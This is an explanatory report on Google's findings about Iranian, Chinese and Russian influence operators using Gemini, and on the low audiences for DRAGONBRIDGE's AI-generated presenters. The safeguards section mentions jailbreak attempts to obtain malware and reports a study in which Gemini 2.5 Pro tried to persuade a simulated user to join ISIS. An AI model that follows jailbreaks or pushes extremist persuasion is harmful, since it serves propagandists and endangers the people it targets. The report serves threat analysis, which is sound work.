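# Google's findings on state influence operations that use Gemini and other AI tools

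## How Google tracks influence operations and what it can measure

Google employs analysts who look for covert propaganda campaigns on its services and publish some of what they find. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes how Iranian, Chinese and Russian propagandists used Gemini, the company's AI assistant, for research, writing and translation. The propagandists worked faster and produced more, but the analysts saw no sign of "novel capabilities", which they did not define but which roughly means things the propagandists could not do before. In *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, Butler (2024) reported that a very large network linked to China had put AI-generated news presenters and images into its posts without gaining significantly more engagement from real viewers.

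The finding about how operators use Gemini rests on different evidence from the finding about who watched DRAGONBRIDGE's content, so the two should not be merged into one claim that AI does little for propagandists.

### Information operations and state hacking

Google defines information operations (IO), also called influence operations, as attempts to "influence online audiences in a deceptive, coordinated manner". Typical methods are sockpuppet accounts, where an operator poses as somebody else, and comment brigading, where many accounts flood the same post with comments. The definition would cover a network of fake accounts even if it posted accurate news, but not a state broadcaster that openly argues for its government, because the broadcaster deceives nobody about who is speaking.

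The definition also does not require a government to be involved. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), which lists the campaigns the company removed that quarter, includes 992 YouTube channels that supported an Indian political party.

The same reports cover state hacking, under the label "advanced persistent threat" (APT), and the January 2025 report gives it more space than it gives propaganda. Hackers want to get into a computer or an account and influence operators want an audience, but their requests to a chatbot can look alike. An Iranian hacking group asked Gemini to translate text into fluent English to help with phishing, and Iranian propagandists asked it to make their text sound like a native speaker's.

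Conclusions about AI's effect on hacking don't carry over to influence operations, or the reverse. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, described criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google's analysts believed AI had helped develop the exploit, the first such case they had found. In the same report, they wrote that AI had not created breakthrough capabilities for influence campaigns.

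### TAG, Mandiant and GTIG

The analysts come from two organisations. One is the Threat Analysis Group (TAG), Google's own team for tracking state-backed attackers. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online* describes how the company rebuilt its security staff around specialised teams after Operation Aurora, a state-backed break-in that Google disclosed in 2010, and profiles TAG among other teams.

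*Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation* (Huntley, 2019) reported that Google's Threat Analysis Group (TAG) was following more than 270 groups from over 50 countries, whose aims included espionage, theft of intellectual property and coordinated disinformation. Google can shut down propaganda campaigns that TAG finds on its services. Huntley's examples include 15 YouTube channels belonging to Russia-affiliated operations aimed at several African countries.

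Mandiant is a security firm that responds to break-ins and sells intelligence about attackers. In *Google + Mandiant*, Kurian (2022) announced in September 2022 that Google had completed its purchase of the firm and would keep the brand. Mandiant's analysts follow influence campaigns on sites that Google does not own. They had come across DRAGONBRIDGE well before the purchase. In *Pro-PRC Influence Campaign Expands to Dozens of Social Media Platforms*, Serabian and Foster (2021) recalled telling customers in June 2019 about hundreds of its fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, which then mainly attacked the Hong Kong protest movement.

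For several years, TAG and Mandiant watched the same network and kept separate records. In September 2024, Blum and Vanderlee (2024) still presented their account of cyber threats to Mexico as a joint post by the two teams. By January 2025, both belonged to Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which signed the Gemini report.

Google took longer to merge the records, introducing a single set of names only in July 2026 with its *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). The accompanying selection of renamed groups does not include DRAGONBRIDGE.

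### DRAGONBRIDGE

TAG has tracked DRAGONBRIDGE since 2019 and calls it the most prolific influence operator it follows. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* gives the fullest description of the network. It runs thousands of accounts at any given time, which it gets from bulk sellers who create Google accounts for profit. Some of the accounts were previously used in money-making schemes, then went dormant before they began posting DRAGONBRIDGE videos.

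Most of those accounts' posts have no political message and are clips of animals, landscapes, food and sport, often with blurred pictures and garbled sound. One video still contained "Lorem Ipsum" placeholder text. Only a small fraction of the accounts comment on current events. These praise China's government and criticise the United States, mostly for Chinese speakers but also in English and other languages.

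The network can produce better videos and other content than this. During China's military drills around Taiwan in August 2022, it dropped the usual spam and quickly uploaded well-produced videos with uniform titles and hashtags. It has also tried human narrators, a talk show with a real presenter on camera, and political cartoons. The network could therefore already make polished video, at least in small quantities, which matters for judging what AI added.

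Other firms call the network Spamouflage or Spamouflage Dragon, but the labels do not cover exactly the same accounts. For instance, Recorded Future (2023) described a network it named Empire Dragon, which had some overlap with Mandiant's DRAGONBRIDGE and only limited overlap with what the analytics firm Graphika called Spamouflage Dragon. Each company defines the network by the accounts it can see, so its figures apply only to its own version of the network.

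DRAGONBRIDGE is also an odd test case for AI because it relies on volume and mostly neglects quality. If AI presenters fail to attract an audience for it, that is decent evidence about low-quality video from throwaway channels, but much weaker evidence about a small, careful operation with a few believable personas.

### Two sources of evidence

Google is unusual in owning both an AI assistant that propagandists use and a video platform where they publish, so its analysts have two separate kinds of records.

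As an AI provider, Google can read the prompts people send to Gemini. Its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) starts by identifying the operator, because a request to rewrite an article about immigration looks harmless until analysts know who sent it. GTIG already tracks known groups through technical signals from their accounts and infrastructure, and it looks for the same signals among Gemini users. For the January 2025 report, analysts then reviewed the matching users' prompts, partly by hand and partly with a language model.

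Google's data don't cover operators it has never identified, or known operators' use of rival chatbots and models run on their own machines. Google suggested that Russian state hackers may have used Gemini so little because they were avoiding Western platforms where they could be monitored, and propagandists could do the same. Outsiders also can't check how Google interprets the prompts, and Google is judging the misuse of its own product.

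Because Google owns YouTube and the blogging service Blogger, it can measure an operation's audience there. When it closes a channel or blog, it knows how many subscribers and views the account had. It can also see which accounts left comments and whether it has assigned them to the same network. This lets Google report on authentic engagement, meaning views, comments and subscriptions from real people outside the operation. Google and, later, Butler both reported that the little engagement DRAGONBRIDGE received came almost entirely from its own accounts. Neither explained how the analysts distinguished authentic engagement from the network's own, which must be harder for views than for comments, since comments have a name attached.

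The count also omits channels that escape detection, and a successful disguise might be one reason a channel draws a large audience. Google wrote that it closed the channels carrying DRAGONBRIDGE's AI presenters as soon as it discovered them, so quick removal, rather than dull videos, may explain some of the low viewing.

Google publishes audience figures only occasionally. Its quarterly lists of removals, which carried the TAG name until the end of 2025, give the number of channels removed but not their views. Google reported removing 5,090 channels in May 2026 from a network linked to China, but didn't name the network or say whether it used AI. Such a count could rise because the network grew or because detection improved, and it doesn't show whether anyone watched the channels.

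For other platforms, Google depends on Mandiant, whose analysts have to work from what is publicly visible. Butler passed on Mandiant's observation that a small subset of DRAGONBRIDGE activity, mainly on X, had drawn more engagement than usual from "seemingly authentic users". The word "seemingly" reflects the limits of public data, since outsiders can hardly confirm that users are authentic without the platform's internal data.

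The Gemini prompts and the audience figures cover some of the same operators, but no one has shown that they cover the same pieces of content. DRAGONBRIDGE's early AI presenters came from a commercial AI service, and Google did not trace any Gemini request to a particular video and its viewers.

### From prompt to persuasion

Five things are easy to confuse in discussions of AI and propaganda: what operators ask AI tools for, what they produce, how many people see it, how many real people respond, and whether anyone changes their mind. An invented example helps to distinguish them.

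Suppose an operator asks Gemini for a ninety-second English script alleging that an American city hid the contamination of its reservoir. Gemini returns fluent text in a few seconds, while writing it would have taken the operator an afternoon. This is a productivity gain even if the operator never publishes the script.

This operator does use the script. A commercial avatar service turns it into a video with a convincing presenter, and the operator uploads the video to 40 channels. The production goes well. Over the next week the copies get 2,000 views, but 1,900 come from the network's own accounts, which open one another's videos to raise the view counts. Only 100 real people have watched. The network also wrote 28 of the 30 comments. Of the two real commenters, one mocks the presenter's voice, and the other, who has distrusted the city government for years, agrees with everything in the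 video.

The operator could truthfully report a fast turnaround, a professional product, 2,000 views and thirty comments without having persuaded anybody. But people can also be persuaded without visibly responding. One of the ninety-eight silent viewers may have come away worried about the water, and no counter on the page would show it.

Google's two sources cover different parts of this story.

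| Stage | Gemini prompts | Removed channels and blogs |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator asks for | Visible, if Google has identified the operator and the operator uses Gemini | Not visible |
| What the operator produces | Gemini's draft only | The finished post, if it appeared on a Google service |
| How many people see it | Not visible | Views and subscribers, with the network's own accounts mixed in |
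| How many real people respond | Not visible | Comments and subscriptions, after removing the network's own |
| Whether anyone changes their mind | Not visible | Not visible |

A prompt (the first row of the table) shows that somebody wanted an article, but not that the article was published (the second row). In May 2026, Google reported that its analysts had not found the material operators had been requesting "in the wild", meaning in a live campaign. The judgement of "no novel capabilities" therefore concerns the top of the table, and would hold even if an ordinary AI-written article reached millions of people.

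The last row is empty because platforms and AI companies don't routinely collect data that shows whether people were persuaded. Measuring persuasion takes something like an experiment, in which researchers compare the opinions of people who saw a video with those of similar people who did not. Viewing figures can still set an upper limit. If only a hundred people watched the reservoir video, it cannot have directly changed more than a hundred people's minds. A large audience would not show that many people were persuaded, since people can watch a video without believing it.

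Even the upper limit applies only to the copies that Google counted. DRAGONBRIDGE posts the same stories on X, Facebook, Reddit and smaller forums, and a story can also spread without its video. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, the network used AI-generated hosts to promote a false "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. According to Butler, almost no real users engaged with it on YouTube. The Taiwanese press covered the campaign and pointed out how few people had watched, but YouTube's figures don't include the readers of that coverage.

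## What operators asked Gemini to do: the January 2025 report

All the prompts analyzed in Google's January 2025 report came from the Gemini web application. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, a company spokesperson said the research ran over the course of 2024. The analysts wanted to know how the groups they tracked used AI and whether any of those uses were new attack or abuse techniques.

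Google published short paraphrases of the requests but not the prompts themselves. It did not say how many prompts there were, how its analysts checked the output of the language model that helped them review the prompts, or how they decided that a request counted as "research" or "content creation". The examples give an idea of the range of requests, but not of how common each kind was.

### Iran

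Google saw eight Iranian influence groups using Gemini, and they sent three quarters of the prompts it attributed to influence operators. Many of their requests started from text they already had. They asked Gemini to translate material, including news-style articles, and to explain what particular phrases meant in context. They also asked it to rewrite a passage on immigration and crime in a chosen style, reword a text about Sharia law and translate Farsi proverbs.

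Many requests were for help getting content noticed. Operators asked for video titles and hashtags, in English and Farsi, that were catchy or made watching seem urgent, and for a French headline that would attract viewers. They also asked for text with search engine optimisation, which means wording and titles chosen to rank a page higher in search results. Some asked how to get more engagement on social media.

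An operator could make these requests one after another to get a borrowed article nearly ready to publish, by translating it, checking the idioms, changing the slant, and then adding a headline and search terms. Google doesn't say that any operator completed the whole sequence.

Some requests had an obvious political purpose, such as those for a report critical of Bahrain or a description of how a popular American TV show perpetuates harmful stereotypes. Others were requests a student might make, such as for synonyms or information about the Iran–Iraq war.

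### China

The three Chinese groups mostly used Gemini to look things up. DRAGONBRIDGE accounted for about three quarters of their activity, and its questions ranged from the features of social media platforms to topics of interest to the Chinese government. The topics Google lists for the three groups include Taiwanese politicians' actions toward China, foreign press coverage of China, and the "five poisons", the Communist Party's label for movements it sees as threats, such as Falun Gong and Taiwanese independence. One operator asked for a profile for a media company, which Google listed under creating personas.

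Google found only "a handful of cases" where DRAGONBRIDGE used Gemini to write articles or other content. That number seems low for a network that relies on volume, possibly because most of its posts are apolitical clips that need no script and its AI presenters came from another company's service. The Gemini prompts may therefore reflect only a small part of the network's use of AI.

### Russia

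Google counted four Russian groups. Half of their activity came from an operator it calls KRYMSKYBRIDGE, which it links to a consulting firm that works with the Russian government. About 40% came from actors associated with organisations that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin once controlled. The remaining tenth or so came from the rest, including Doppelganger, a campaign known for imitating the websites of Western newspapers.

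General research made up most of the Russian activity, and translation was also common. Operators also asked for a proposal for a social media agency, a content strategy for different platforms and regions, and ideas for a PR campaign with matching visuals. A consulting firm might make requests like these, though Google doesn't say which group sent them.

The Russian operators also asked about AI itself. They wanted to know about tools for building a chatbot, developer tools for working with language models, and the API details of online services (an API is the interface through which software uses a service). Google thought the operators might want to develop AI on infrastructure they control.

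### Shares without counts

Iranian operators sent three quarters of all influence prompts, which left one quarter for everyone else. DRAGONBRIDGE sent three quarters of the Chinese prompts in that remaining quarter. Because Russian operators also sent prompts, DRAGONBRIDGE's share of the total was less than 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, or about 19%.

Google doesn't give the split between China and Russia. The last column of this table assumes, purely for illustration, that they sent equal numbers.

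| Operator | Share of its own country's activity | Highest possible share of all influence prompts | Share if China and Russia sent equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Iranian groups together | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| DRAGONBRIDGE | About 75% | About 19% | About 9% |
| KRYMSKYBRIDGE | 50% | About 13% | About 6% |
| Former Prigozhin organisations | About 40% | About 10% | About 5% |

If the prompts were split equally, DRAGONBRIDGE would have sent about as many as the average Iranian group, even though it posts a huge amount. A network can evidently post a lot without using Gemini much.

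These percentages don't show how much operators used Gemini. Iran's share could represent 300 prompts from one office trying out a new tool for a few weeks, or 300,000 from operators who used it daily.

Prompt counts are also a poor measure of effect. A clumsy user who keeps rephrasing a request may send more prompts than a skilled one. Google noticed something like this among North Korean hackers, whose repeated requests for webcam-recording code suggested they were frustrated with the answers. A single good prompt, however, can produce an article that thousands of people read. Iran's large share makes it the heaviest user of Gemini among the operators Google identified, but not necessarily the most effective propagandist.

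### Productivity gains without novel capabilities

Google reported productivity gains but no novel capabilities. It inferred the gains from the kinds of tasks operators gave Gemini, and did not time their work or compare a group's output before and after it started using Gemini. The inference is reasonable, since a chatbot translates an article faster than a person can, but the size of the gains is unknown.

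Novelty is easier to judge in hacking than in propaganda, because analysts can compare a hacking request with techniques that are already public. Google's analysts told TechTarget that the activity they saw involved "researching existing and previously published techniques" for moving through a network and avoiding detection. Their report has no similar standard for propaganda. A government can always hire more writers and translators, so under a strict definition almost nothing a chatbot writes would count as a new capability.

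A fairer test is whether a group did something it could not have done with its existing staff. Google's conclusion would have been wrong if, for example, an operator had connected a language model to hundreds of fake accounts that argued with real people all day, or if a group with no Arabic speakers had run a convincing campaign in Arabic. Google's examples include nothing like this, though the Russian operators' questions about chatbots and developer tools point towards the first. But Google reviewed the web application, and an operator who wanted to automate hundreds of accounts would probably use an API.

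Later requests to ChatGPT came closer. Accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. Even this may only be a cheaper way to run bots, which propagandists have used for years.

Cheaper production can matter a lot even if it isn't novel. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* that the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's "troll farm", had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of its work on the 2016 US election. If AI allows a much smaller team to produce as much, groups that could never have paid 400 people can run similar operations.

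*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measured such a gain at DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other sites nearly word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, and its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busier earlier period. The researchers could not rule out other changes in the operation at the same time. They also ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

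By Google's standard, DC Weekly gained productivity but no novel capability, because it was still republishing other people's news with a slant. However, it had previously depended on a few sites that already had the tone it wanted, and now it could also take material from Russian state media or mainstream American outlets and rewrite it in that tone.

Rewriting can also make an operation harder to detect. Williams and colleagues explain that operators used to paste identical messages into many accounts or vary the wording by simple rules, so anyone who saw several copies could spot the pattern. A language model can word every copy differently. Fluent translation also removes the clumsy English that used to expose some foreign operators.

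Google summed up AI's effect as letting threat actors "move faster and at higher volume", and contrasted this with "disruptive change". Whether the contrast holds depends on what was limiting the operation. DRAGONBRIDGE already posted far more videos than real people watched, so extra volume helps it little. DC Weekly needed a constant supply of plausible articles to look like a newspaper, so extra volume helps it a lot. Google's phrase "no novel capabilities" fits the examples it published, but it would fit both of these operations equally well, even though they benefit so differently from volume.

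Google also predicted that the language models then available "on their own are unlikely to enable breakthrough capabilities". In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models, including Gemini 3, were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Earlier work in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Propagandists who can be more persuasive than professional campaigners at almost no cost may have a new capability, provided that people read their arguments.

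### Operators and tools outside the sample

Google saw only three Russian hacking groups using Gemini, mostly for tasks that looked harmless. It suggested that they might be avoiding monitoring, using Russian AI tools, running models on their own machines, or favouring a different Western model. The same explanations could apply to influence operators. DC Weekly, for example, used a Western model that wasn't Google's.

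A single company may see little of an influence operation, as a Chinese case shows. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running locally. Without them, OpenAI would have known little beyond the refused request.

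Local models don't require a government's resources either. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that small models running on ordinary hardware can produce coherent political messages in an assigned persona. Operators also divide work between products. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) described a Russian influence operator who used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for a separate AI video model.

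The risk of monitoring doesn't deter every operator. DRAGONBRIDGE used Gemini even though Google had been closing its accounts for years. Russian hackers also seem less reluctant to use AI tools than they were. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026), a brief on Google's later research, reported that Russian cyber groups now use ChatGPT and Gemini extensively for malware and other hacking tasks. Still, the operators missing from the January 2025 report are probably the more careful ones, and careful operators may well be better at their jobs.

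Propagandists can also benefit from Gemini without using it, and a review of operators' prompts would miss this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* described how AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas in 2026.

### Safeguards against persuasive writing

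Google reported that nobody it observed had bypassed Gemini's safety controls. Its examples all concern code and hacking. Some threat actors pasted in jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules) and added requests for ransomware or other malware. One hacking group asked for a program to flood a website with traffic, got a refusal and gave up. Others asked for help phishing Gmail users or getting past Google's account verification.

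The chapter on influence operations doesn't mention any jailbreaks or refusals. Google says that Gemini assisted with "common tasks like creating content" and gave safety responses to more elaborate or openly malicious requests. Writing a catchier headline is a common task no matter who asks for it, so the propagandists probably saw no need to get around the safeguards. Similarly, Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that hackers can speed up much of their work with code that violates no guardrail.

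Williams and colleagues tested this kind of writing by giving 13 language models 2,200 requests for election disinformation, such as false news that a British voting date had changed or invented accusations against members of parliament. They used no jailbreaks. Most models largely complied, and Gemini 1.0 Pro was one of only three that explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts in either category. But many requests looked innocent in isolation. One type asked for the bio of a left-wing or right-wing Twitter user in a particular town, which is hard for a model to refuse without also refusing novelists and students who ask for the same thing.

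Models did not always refuse openly harmful requests either. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to persuade a simulated user of various claims, some of them extreme. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model than those in Google's study, tried to talk the user into joining ISIS after the user had objected. The experiment measured whether models attempt persuasion, not whether they succeed. Neither study suggests that refusals would have much hindered an operator who wanted articles and headlines.

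Google could settle the matter by publishing how often Gemini refuses such requests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish evaluations of how well their safeguards work.

### How Google and others used the finding

Google had reasons to welcome its finding that Gemini had not given hostile states novel capabilities. It released the report on 29 January 2025 alongside recommendations for policymakers, according to Google's *AI and security* (2025). In *AI and the future of national security*, published the same day, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, cited the lack of novel capabilities as evidence that "the defenders are still ahead — for now". He then asked the government for export policies that help American companies and for faster public purchasing of AI.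 A contrary finding would have been awkward for that argument. But Google also had a reason to report alarming findings, because they help the threat intelligence business it runs through Mandiant.

A week later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute focused on national security, responded with *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025). FDD agreed that the effect was small but ended its headline with "Yet". It argued that press coverage had focused on AI-made content, while Google's examples also showed operators using AI to plan. Chinese operators, for instance, could compare social media platforms before choosing where to run a campaign.

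FDD sometimes inferred more from the prompts than they support. It wrote that Iran accounted for three quarters of all "cases" in which adversaries used Gemini for influence operations, but Google had counted prompts, and a single operation can involve thousands of them. FDD also thought Iran's questions about politics in other countries were probably meant to help polarise people there. That is plausible, but an operator may ask the same questions just to get an article's background right.

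FDD based its judgement that the effect was small mostly on evidence other than the Gemini prompts. Its own researchers had concluded that AI did not significantly transform foreign influence operations before the 2024 US election. OpenAI had reported that its products did not meaningfully increase such operations' audience engagement, and US intelligence agencies had said in September 2024 that AI helped "improve and accelerate" parts of them without revolutionising them. This evidence was a sounder basis for judging effect than the prompts were. FDD had less support for the "yet", which implied that the effect could grow. It urged the intelligence agencies to study how hostile states and groups such as Hezbollah might use AI, arguing that adversaries would keep trying.

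## Who watched: audience figures for DRAGONBRIDGE's AI content

Google has published detailed audience figures for DRAGONBRIDGE for 2022 and 2023. They cover the DRAGONBRIDGE channels that Google removed from YouTube, whether or not those channels used AI. Google gave the 2022 figures in its review of that year, and Butler gave the 2023 figures in June 2024.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels disabled | 53,177 | Over 57,000 |
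| Channels with no subscribers | 58% | 80% |
| Videos with no views | 42% | 30% |
| Videos with fewer than 100 views | 83% | Over 65% |
| Videos with 100 views or more (by subtraction) | 17% | Under 35% |

The network's blogs also drew few readers. Of those that Google closed in December 2022, nearly 95% had ten views or fewer and over 96% had no comments.

Between the two years, the number of channels with at least one subscriber fell from about 22,000 to about 11,000. But fewer videos went unwatched, and the share with at least 100 views about doubled. Google suspended over 900,000 of the network's videos in 2023, so roughly 300,000 of them may have reached 100 views.

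The network could easily have supplied these views itself, so the increase may not reflect a growing audience. Getting 300,000 videos to 100 views each takes 30 million views. Google says DRAGONBRIDGE runs "thousands of accounts" at any given time. If it had 10,000, each would have had to open eight or nine videos a day, which a simple script can do. Google found in both years that nearly all the engagement came from the network's own accounts. Videos may also have stayed online longer in 2023 before Google removed them.

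The subscriber figures also suggest that DRAGONBRIDGE's real audience wasn't growing, because some of the people who enjoyed a channel would have subscribed to it. DRAGONBRIDGE may not even have attracted the subscribers it had, since a channel on a second-hand account could keep its previous owner's followers.

The percentages don't rule out a few widely watched videos, however. They show how many videos stayed below 100 views but not how many views the others got, and neither post gives a total. Ten videos with half a million real viewers each would not visibly change any number in the table. The main evidence against such videos is Google's statement about where the engagement came from.

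### Removals since 2023

Google's quarterly bulletins don't name DRAGONBRIDGE, but one recurring entry very probably refers to it. The July entry in Google's third-quarter *TAG Bulletin* (2023) reports 7,467 channels and 183 blogs from an "ongoing investigation" into operations linked to China. Most of the channels uploaded spam in Chinese about music, entertainment and lifestyle, and "a very small subset" covered China and US foreign affairs. Google describes DRAGONBRIDGE the same way elsewhere. Newer bulletins still mention the ongoing investigation and the foreign affairs content, but not the spam.

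If the entry does refer to DRAGONBRIDGE, the network kept rebuilding. Google's *TAG Bulletins* (2025) list 15,876 of these channels for the first quarter of 2025, 7,735 for the second, and 11,514 for the third. That makes 35,125 in nine months, a somewhat slower pace than in 2023. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) adds 5,952, and the second-quarter bulletin adds 9,173.

Google removed about a third fewer channels in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but January accounts for the drop. Google removed 11,697 channels in January 2025. From February to June, it removed slightly more in 2026 (12,871) than in 2025 (11,914).

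The bulletins omit view counts, so the detailed audience figures stop at the end of 2023. AI video and language tools have improved a great deal since then.

### The first AI presenters and images

In late 2022, the network promoted two videos from a made-up news outlet called Wolf News, each with a lifelike presenter. Graphika first took the presenters for paid actors, according to its report *Deepfake It Till You Make It*. A reverse image search then found the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, including one for freight brokers in which the man introduces himself as an avatar. Both were stock characters sold by Synthesia, a British AI video company whose subscriptions started at $30 a month. Graphika had not previously seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated people.

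None of the Wolf News videos that Graphika identified had more than 300 views. Few other view counts for the network's AI content have been published, and this figure doesn't show whether the AI presenters attracted more viewers. Most of the network's YouTube videos that year had fewer than 100 views, so an AI video with 250 would have been one of its more popular ones, though still a failure as propaganda.

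Apart from the presenters, the videos were much like the network's older ones. They used stock images and news footage with a robotic English voiceover, and the scripts were full of grammatical errors. One video accused the US government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" about gun violence. Graphika thought the software's main benefit was fast, cheap production.

Mandiant recorded two more cases in 2023. *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (Cantos, Riddell and Revelli, 2023) reported that DRAGONBRIDGE posted several AI-generated images in March to support stories attacking American leaders. The journalist Eliot Higgins had made one of them with the image generator Midjourney, apparently to demonstrate what the tool could do. In May, the network used an AI news presenter in a short video, probably made with a service from the company D-ID.

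Mandiant's analysts saw no significant engagement with the images or the presenter, but they published no view counts. Cantos and colleagues noted that DRAGONBRIDGE's other posts typically drew little engagement too.

Microsoft, which calls the network Storm-1376, tracked its AI content separately and reached a similar judgement. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* put its findings under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)". In one example, according to Quartz, the network used AI-generated photos to blame the US government for wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, claiming that they resulted from tests of a "weather weapon". Microsoft thought such content had little effect on audiences but that China's continued experiments "may prove effective down the line".

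### The "secret history" campaign in Taiwan

The "secret history" campaign before Taiwan's election on 13 January 2024 was DRAGONBRIDGE's largest known use of AI up to mid-2024. The most detailed account is *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The campaign spread a 318-page document that falsely accused President Tsai Ing-wen of corruption and promiscuity. The operators put it on Zenodo, a site where researchers share data. From 2 January, accounts linked to the network posted about the document on X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok, and sent the link to well-known Chinese-language commentators.

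On YouTube, ASPI counted at least 490 videos about the document between 4 and 10 January. YouTube then suspended all the channels. One video used a photorealistic talking portrait from D-ID that required a paid subscription, and another seemed to come from an app made by Mobvoi, a Chinese AI company. Butler put the total at thousands of videos and comments combined. Some videos had AI hosts that looked real at first glance, while others were plainly computer animation.

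The network also tried to reach ordinary YouTube users' audiences by commenting on their videos with links to its own videos and the document. Butler found that almost no real users engaged, but he gave no view counts.

The low engagement reflects the accounts and the speed of their removal as well as the videos. According to AI Labs' *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024), most of the accounts were created from 5 to 8 January and had uploaded only "secret history" videos, so they were not set up to build an audience of their own. A channel created on 8 January and gone by 10 January started with no subscribers and had two days to find viewers. An established news channel might have attracted more viewers with the same AI hosts.

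On election day, the network also posted what was probably AI-generated audio of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, endorsing a candidate. Gou had dropped out of the race in November and had made no such endorsement. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) reported that YouTube took the clip down before it reached a wider audience. Because of that early removal, the clip's view count can't show whether voters would have believed it.

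The AI-hosted videos also spread beyond YouTube. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing (part II)* found them on X, Facebook and a website mainly devoted to literary works.

ASPI judged that Chinese interference as a whole probably had a minimal effect on the result, though it said the effect was difficult to assess. The Democratic Progressive Party, which the campaign opposed, kept the presidency but lost its majority in parliament. ASPI thought discontent over domestic policy and living costs was a more likely cause of that loss than propaganda.

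### The exception on X

Only a small set of accounts drew unusual engagement from apparently real users, mostly on X. In 2023, Mandiant saw these accounts use more careful methods to post about American politics. Butler still called the engagement "limited". He gave no figures for accounts, likes or followers, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

These accounts differed from the network's usual ones in at least four ways:

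- They posed as people living in the United States.
- They joined "follow trains", threads in which users agree to follow one another, to attract followers who didn't know who ran the account.
- They used AI-generated images.
- They copied posts from real users.

Any of these changes could have raised engagement, and three of them don't need AI. Follow trains give an account followers before it has posted anything interesting, although people who follow back out of courtesy may never look at its posts. Copied posts replace the network's clumsy English with a native speaker's. To isolate the effect of the images, Mandiant would have needed to compare these accounts with similar ones that used the other three methods and ordinary photographs, and Butler mentions no such comparison.

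*Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), describes @Harlan_RNC, an account the network ran on X before the 2024 US election. The face in its profile picture, probably AI-generated, also appeared as the narrator of a video linked to the network. AI may have helped make this invented American recognisable across several posts, which would have been harder with a stock photograph. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also found that obviously synthetic images, lips out of sync with the sound, and faulty grammar often exposed the network's American personas as fake.

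### Did AI bring more real viewers?

Butler wrote that DRAGONBRIDGE's use of AI videos and images "has not resulted in significantly higher engagement from real viewers". The sentence compares AI content with the network's other content, but Google has never published separate figures for the two and didn't explain what would count as "significantly higher".

A fair comparison would be between political videos that use AI presenters and political videos that don't, in the same language and after the same time online. Overall averages are a poor substitute because most of DRAGONBRIDGE's videos are apolitical filler. Outsiders can't make the comparison because, as ASPI complained, researchers have no access to archives of the accounts that platforms take down.

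AI could also multiply a near-zero audience without making it large. If an ordinary political video from the network attracted three real viewers and an AI presenter doubled that to six, Butler's sentence would still be fair, because three extra viewers make no practical difference. The claim is convincing if it means that AI didn't give the network a real audience, but much weaker if it means that AI had no effect on how many people watched.

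Removal lowers the views of all the network's videos, so it distorts the comparison only if Google catches AI videos earlier or later than the rest. It may well catch them earlier, because hundreds of new channels with synthetic hosts all discussing the same document are easier to spot than a blurry clip of a landscape. Channels that Google never found could distort the figures in the other direction.

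Early removal affects Google's evidence about who engaged less than it affects the raw view counts. Taking a video down early cuts off both real and fake viewers, and nearly all the accounts that had already reacted belonged to the network. Early removal could still bias this evidence somewhat, because the network's accounts can respond within minutes while real viewers may take days to find a video. But the same pattern held in 2022 and 2023 across tens of thousands of channels, and Google is unlikely to have caught every one of them just before real people arrived.

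Google attributed the failure to poor content, especially in English. AI presenters did little to improve it. The Wolf News scripts had grammatical errors, and the Taiwan videos had awkward phrases that suggested machine translation. The network's human narrators and real talk-show host had not attracted an audience in 2022 either, so a lack of convincing presenters was probably not the problem.

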